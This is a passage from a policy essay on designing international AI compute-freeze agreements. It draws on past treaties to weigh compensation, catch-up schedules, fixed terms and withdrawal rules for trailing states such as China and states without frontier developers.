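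If a common ceiling is about as safe as an unequal freeze and the leader could accept it, there is no good case for a lasting unequal freeze, though there may still be one for a short freeze. Suppose that agreeing on a common ceiling would take two years longer, and that each year of racing carries a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Racing until the fairer agreement was reached would add an almost 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the trailing state could reasonably accept a freeze at present levels while the talks continued. The MIRI draft's exemption for existing models would need a similar justification, which is hard to give without an end date.

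## Terms that could make an AI freeze acceptable to trailing states

An offer to trailing states has to specify what they receive, how far they may catch up and when the limits end. Past agreements combined these terms in very different ways. The table leaves out the American freeze campaign of the 1980s, which never led to an agreement.

| Case | Limits on | Gap at the start | Offer to trailing states | Term | Who could end it | Did they stay? |
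|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaty, 1922 | Battleships and carriers | Japan at 60% of American tonnage | A halt to new bases in much of the Pacific | Until at least the end of 1936 | Any party, for all, on two years' notice | Until the end of 1936 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | National bomb programmes | About seven American bombs to none | Shared control and later American disarmament | No end date | Never in force | The Soviet Union refused |
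| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Number of nuclear states | Just under 40,000 warheads to none | Civil technology and disarmament talks | 25 years, then indefinite | A majority in 1995; each party can leave | Nearly all; India never joined |
| Missile freeze, 1972 | Missile launchers | United States at 73% of the Soviet total, but ahead in warheads | Freedom to add warheads and bombers | Five years | Either party, on six months' notice | Yes, even after it expired |
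| Test ban, 1996 | Nuclear explosions | 1,030 American tests to one Indian test | An end to the nuclear states' own tests | No end date | Not yet in force | Most signed; India refused |
| Iran deal, 2015 | Uranium enrichment | Five nuclear-armed parties; Iran had no bomb | Sanctions relief | 10 to 25 years for most limits | One party could bring back UN sanctions | Until 2019, a year after the United States left |
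| Ozone treaty, 1987 and 1990 | CFCs | Rich countries used 88% | Ten more years, and payment of conversion costs | No end date | Each party can leave | Yes |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Rich countries' emissions | About 20 tonnes per American, 3 per Chinese | No limits of their own | 2008 to 2012 at first | Each party could leave | Yes, but the United States never ratified |

Trailing states did best under the Montreal Protocol on ozone, which paid them as they converted their factories and protected them if the money failed to arrive. The Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan, and India refused the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Both agreements would have let the leading nuclear states keep their bombs with no deadline for giving them up.

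This pattern has exceptions. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty stayed in even though the nuclear states did not disarm, largely because the treaty also restrained their neighbours. Japan received its main concession at once and still left. Iran received most of its compensation on the first day, but the United States could take it back and did. Good terms therefore have to keep the leader in the agreement as well as the trailing state.

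Eight cases can't establish much, and these are not a random sample. They are famous, mostly involve great powers, and leave out any freeze that governments dropped before announcing it. They also differ in several ways at once. The ozone treaty had the best payments, but CFCs also had cheap substitutes, so nobody can say how much of its success came from the money.

### Paying a state that has already stopped

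A trailing state that halts its programme needs to be compensated beforehand or while the halt continues. Suppose halting costs the state 2 a year, and the leader offers 24 over ten years but withdraws after three. By then the halt has cost the state 6, and it has to spend another 3 to rehire its engineers and restart its plants.

| Schedule, with annual payments at the start of each year | Received after three years | Result for the trailing state |
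|---|---|---|
| 24 in advance | 24 | +15 |
| 4 in advance, then 2 a year | 10 | +1 |
| 2.4 a year | 7.2 | −1.8 |
| 24 after ten years | 0 | −9 |

If a trailing state freezes its AI work in return for a payment after ten years, the leader could refuse to pay once the trailing state has already given up a decade of development. A promise of later restraint, such as the disarmament talks pledged in the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, carries the same risk. Annual payments limit the loss, because the trailing state can resume work as soon as the leader misses one.

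Full payment in advance protects the trailing state best but moves the risk to the leader, since the trailing state could take the 24 and start building again. Once paid, it would also have less reason to stay in the freeze. The European Society of International Law's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* argues that Iran has little to lose by leaving the treaty because it gets few benefits from its current membership. A deposit that covers the cost of restarting, followed by annual payments, is a better compromise.

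If the leader offers a trailing state **computing power**, putting the chips on the recipient's own territory comes close to compensating it in advance, provided that the leader cannot switch them off. The leader will want a switch because the same chips could help to train a forbidden model. One solution is a switch that requires two keys, one held by the leader and the other by an agency in which recipients vote. The recipient would also have a reason to keep to the agreement because it would need regular replacements.

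**Model access** through an online service is less secure because it can be cut off, as the American suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed. A copy in the recipient's own data centre is much harder to take back, but it can leak, and users can remove its safeguards. Leading states should therefore provide copies only of models that would do limited harm if misused. For stronger models, the agreement could suspend the recipient's duties if the service stopped for more than, say, 60 days.

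Money is the easiest compensation to protect. The leader could deposit three years' payments with a neutral bank, which would release them as inspectors confirmed that the recipient was keeping to the limits. The agreement could also protect help already under way. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws (Huikuri, 2023). A similar rule could require a leader that withdrew to keep supplying spare parts and software for chips it had already delivered. The leader could still break this rule, so the deposit would matter more.

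**Security guarantees** are promises that the guarantor decides whether to keep only when an attack comes. A leader can offer stronger assurance by limiting its own forces from the start, as the United States and Britain did with their Pacific bases. In AI, it could share the software flaws its models discover, so that other states can fix their systems before an attack.

The terms a state can obtain also depend on what it could do if it left the agreement. Völkerrechtsblog's *Wind of (Nuclear) Change* (2026) argues that in certain circumstances Germany could lawfully leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that it could trade this freedom for renewed security guarantees. A country that could not build the forbidden technology would have much less to trade.

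Leading states give up little by granting trailing states **seats in decisions**, and they can do so on the first day. These seats help trailing states enforce the rest of the bargain, but only if the leaders cannot outvote them. Under the ozone treaty, decisions about inadequate aid need a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. An AI agreement could require the same two majorities for extensions and amendments, which would give trailing states a joint veto but not individual ones.

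### A catch-up schedule

A catch-up allowance also compensates trailing states, and a state that can build for itself does not have to wait for others to deliver that compensation. In the following schedule, the leader holds its computing power at 100 while the trailing state grows from 60 to 80 over ten years, an average of two points a year, or 2.9 per cent compounded annually.

| Year | Leader | Trailing state, two points a year | Trailing state, 2.9% a year | Gap at two points a year |
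|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 60.0 | 40 |
| 2 | 100 | 64 | 63.6 | 36 |
| 5 | 100 | 70 | 69.3 | 30 |
| 8 | 100 | 76 | 75.5 | 24 |
| 10 | 100 | 80 | 80.0 | 20 |

If the deal ends in year five, the gap is 30 and the trailing state has made half of its permitted gain. It could protect itself by asking for larger increases at the start. Increases of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2 in the first five years would bring it to 76, with only 4 points left to gain afterwards.

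The schedule can still favour the leader. Without the freeze, a trailing state that added 10 a year to the leader's 5 would have drawn level in eight years. Under the schedule, it is still 20 behind after ten years. If both states then return to their earlier growth rates, it draws level in year 14, so the leader keeps its lead six years longer despite granting a catch-up allowance.

If the leader would have added 10 a year and the trailing state only 5, the gap would have grown to 90 in ten years instead of shrinking to 20. A leader that expects to pull away therefore has a strong reason to refuse, unless it believes the race is very dangerous.

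Even a leader that expects to lose its lead may hesitate, because every step makes the trailing state harder to bargain with and more dangerous if it breaks the agreement. In work on investment treaties, Huikuri argues that a state whose relative economic position has improved since it signed can threaten more credibly to leave, and so demand new terms. The leader might likewise grant 20 points under the first agreement and then face a demand for 20 more. Small steps help, for the reason Powell's work on gradual shifts in power suggests, but they don't remove the problem.

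For AI, the parties could spread the same 20 points over 20 months, since the American lead over China is probably only a few months. They would also have to decide whether research may continue.

This kind of schedule suits a rival close behind. A state that starts at 1 instead of 60 would reach only 1.3 after ten years of growth at 2.9 per cent. If it gained two points a year instead, it could reach 21, but it probably could not afford the chips. Such a state may prefer access to working models now over a right to train its own later. China has the opposite priority, because using American models would make it dependent on its main rival.

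India and the European Union fall between these positions because both want more capacity of their own, and poorer states may want it later too. The agreement could let neighbours pool their allowances, so ten states with 2 points each could build a shared 20-point cluster. Pooling would require little of the leaders at first, and it would partly address the complaint that a freeze keeps newcomers out for good.

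### Why governments choose fixed terms

Governments often agree in advance that a treaty will end. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, finds that fixed terms were more common than indefinite ones in a random sample of 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004. She also finds that governments tend to choose fixed terms when they are unsure how the gains from cooperation will change. About half of international security treaties have a fixed term, which averages five years, according to her figures in *Networked Nonproliferation*.

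Koremenos's example of the International Coffee Agreement of 1962 closely resembles a dispute over a freeze. The agreement limited exports to support the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African countries, whose production was growing quickly, wanted shares that could change. Koremenos thinks the countries could not have settled the dispute without a limited term. With one, each country could accept its quota for a few years and then negotiate again. The exporters changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent.

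Brazil, the leading coffee producer, lost more than a fifth of its share without destroying the agreement, whereas Japan in the 1930s had no comparable way to improve its naval ratio. But a smaller coffee quota reduced Brazil's income, not its military security. The statistics also mainly show what governments choose under uncertainty and don't prove that a fixed term makes an arms agreement last.

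A fixed term also matters when a party discovers that it has made a bad bargain. Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025), in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, model agreements that favour one side, although nobody knows at first which. Each party joins if it is optimistic enough and quits once it is sufficiently convinced that the agreement favours the other. Such agreements can last too long or end too soon, and vaguer terms prolong them because the parties learn more slowly. In an AI freeze, accurate measurements of who was gaining could therefore lead the loser to quit. Hiding those measurements would undermine the loser's consent, so it's better to publish them and let the loser ask for new terms at a scheduled review.

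### Renewal, withdrawal and the race before expiry

A freeze agreement can either expire unless the parties renew it or continue until they end it. Suppose that another period of the freeze is worth 10 to the leader and 4 to the trailing state, compared with having no agreement. The trailing state wants extra help that would reduce the leader's gain by 3. If the agreement expires without the trailing state's consent, the leader does better to provide the help and keep 7 than to lose all 10. If the agreement continues until both agree to end it, the leader can refuse and keep 10.

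Continuing a freeze therefore favours the party that likes the existing terms, usually the leader. Letting it lapse favours whichever party can manage best without an agreement, which could also be the leader if it has idle data centres and values another term of the freeze at only 1 or 2.

A lapse can also end limits that both sides still need. Finke cites New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which ran for ten years and could be extended by at most five. The two governments extended it shortly before it was due to end. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired.

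A compromise would continue the limits for one more year if talks fail, while raising the trailing state's allowance by a point each month. The limits would stay in place after a missed deadline, but delay would hurt the leader more each month.

Withdrawal clauses create a similar choice. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) studied 142 treaties and found that 60 per cent had such a clause. According to Helfer's summary of the results in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, more than half of the security agreements had no withdrawal clause, and treaties that required notice usually asked for six or 12 months. Notice periods tended to be longer where parties had a reason to cheat. Treaties were more likely to make parties wait longer before they could leave where the main difficulty was keeping a promise later.

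In an unequal freeze, the parties could bar the leader from leaving during the first year, when the trailing state is giving up most. After that, they could require the leader to give enough notice for the trailing state to restart its programme. If restarting takes a year, Finke's four-month notice period would leave the trailing state exposed for eight months. The parties could instead require 12 months' notice from the leader and four from the trailing state.

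A right to leave is worth much more to some states than to others. Helfer counted withdrawals from only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, but powerful states have used the threat of withdrawal effectively. In the 1990s the United States and the European Communities left the old world trade agreement and joined the new World Trade Organization, which forced developing countries to accept the new organization's whole package of rules. Weaker states might have more influence if they left together. *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT* (Pretorius and Sauer, 2022) discusses withdrawal as a political tool to advance nuclear disarmament.

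Short terms suit AI because the lead and the best way to measure it could both change within a year. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes one proposal to review limits on training compute at least once a year and another to revise them as often as every couple of months. But in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, an earlier model by Koremenos, random variation in results counts against renegotiation. This is a reason to avoid very frequent bargaining, since one impressive Chinese model might be a lucky result rather than evidence that the American lead had gone. Governments could probably not manage a review more than once a year.

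Preparation for a race after the freeze is a bigger problem when terms are short. If developers know the end date, they can buy chips, build empty data centres and plan training runs to begin as soon as the freeze ends. Each side also has reason to start before the other. If preparation takes six months, it affects a tenth of a five-year term but half of a one-year term.

The parties could reduce this danger by setting a two-year term and voting each year on whether to add another. A failed vote would leave a year in which inspectors could still watch what both sides were building. After that, the training limit could double every two months instead of disappearing at once, so a side that started early would gain less.

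### A package for China

Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, argues that a state that expects to grow stronger will often demand either a larger share of the benefits or an easier exit before it joins. China would probably ask for both. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, it had about 20 units of AI computing power for every 100 in the United States. One possible package is:

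- the same limit on each training run for both countries;
- a fixed American total of computing power, while China's total rises by one point a month for two years, from 20 to 44;
- American approval of a first batch of chips when the agreement starts, and of further batches each month as inspectors confirm that China is keeping to the limits;
- a ban on sabotaging each other's data centres and nuclear command systems, from the first day;
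- equal votes on any change to the rules;
- a two-year term with a yearly vote on extension.

The United States would have a serious objection, because it would be helping its closest rival to more than double its computing power, and China could refuse to renew after two years and keep the chips. Monthly deliveries would let the United States stop shipments at the first violation, but it could not recover the chips it had already sent. China could expel the inspectors and use those chips for a forbidden training run.

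The strength of this objection depends on what would happen without the agreement. If China is already closing the gap quickly, the United States gives up less than it seems to, and it gains inspections and two years of restraint. If export controls would keep China far behind, the United States gives up much more. The negotiators could reduce the allowance, but China would refuse one that was too small. If each government is confident it will win the race and neither fears a catastrophe very much, no allowance will satisfy both.

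### A package for states without frontier developers

Most other states could not threaten to restart a frontier programme, because they never had one. An early end date would give them little leverage, so they should ask for dependable deliveries over a longer term:

- 1,000 advanced chips on their own territory when they join, with replacements every few years;
- copies of models that the parties consider safe enough to share, and online access to some stronger ones;
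- three years of running costs in a neutral bank;
- suspension of their own duties if the leaders stop deliveries for six months;
- a joint veto over extensions and amendments;
- a right to pool their allowances and train models together, up to the common limit;
- a five-year term, with a review every year.

The chips would be fairly cheap for the leaders. The package's worst weakness is that it could turn these states into permanent customers. Engineers who only run other countries' models do not learn how to build their own, so by the time a group of states could afford a large training run, it might lack the people to carry it out. The leaders would also decide which models to offer and could withhold the best ones on safety grounds, which would sometimes be justified.

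Places for foreign engineers in the leaders' laboratories would help, although the leaders would probably restrict those too. India, which already has many engineers and wants more computing power of its own, could reasonably reject this package and ask for a catch-up schedule instead. A government with neither the engineers nor the money would probably accept, because without the agreement it would still depend on foreign AI and would have no deposit, chips or vote.
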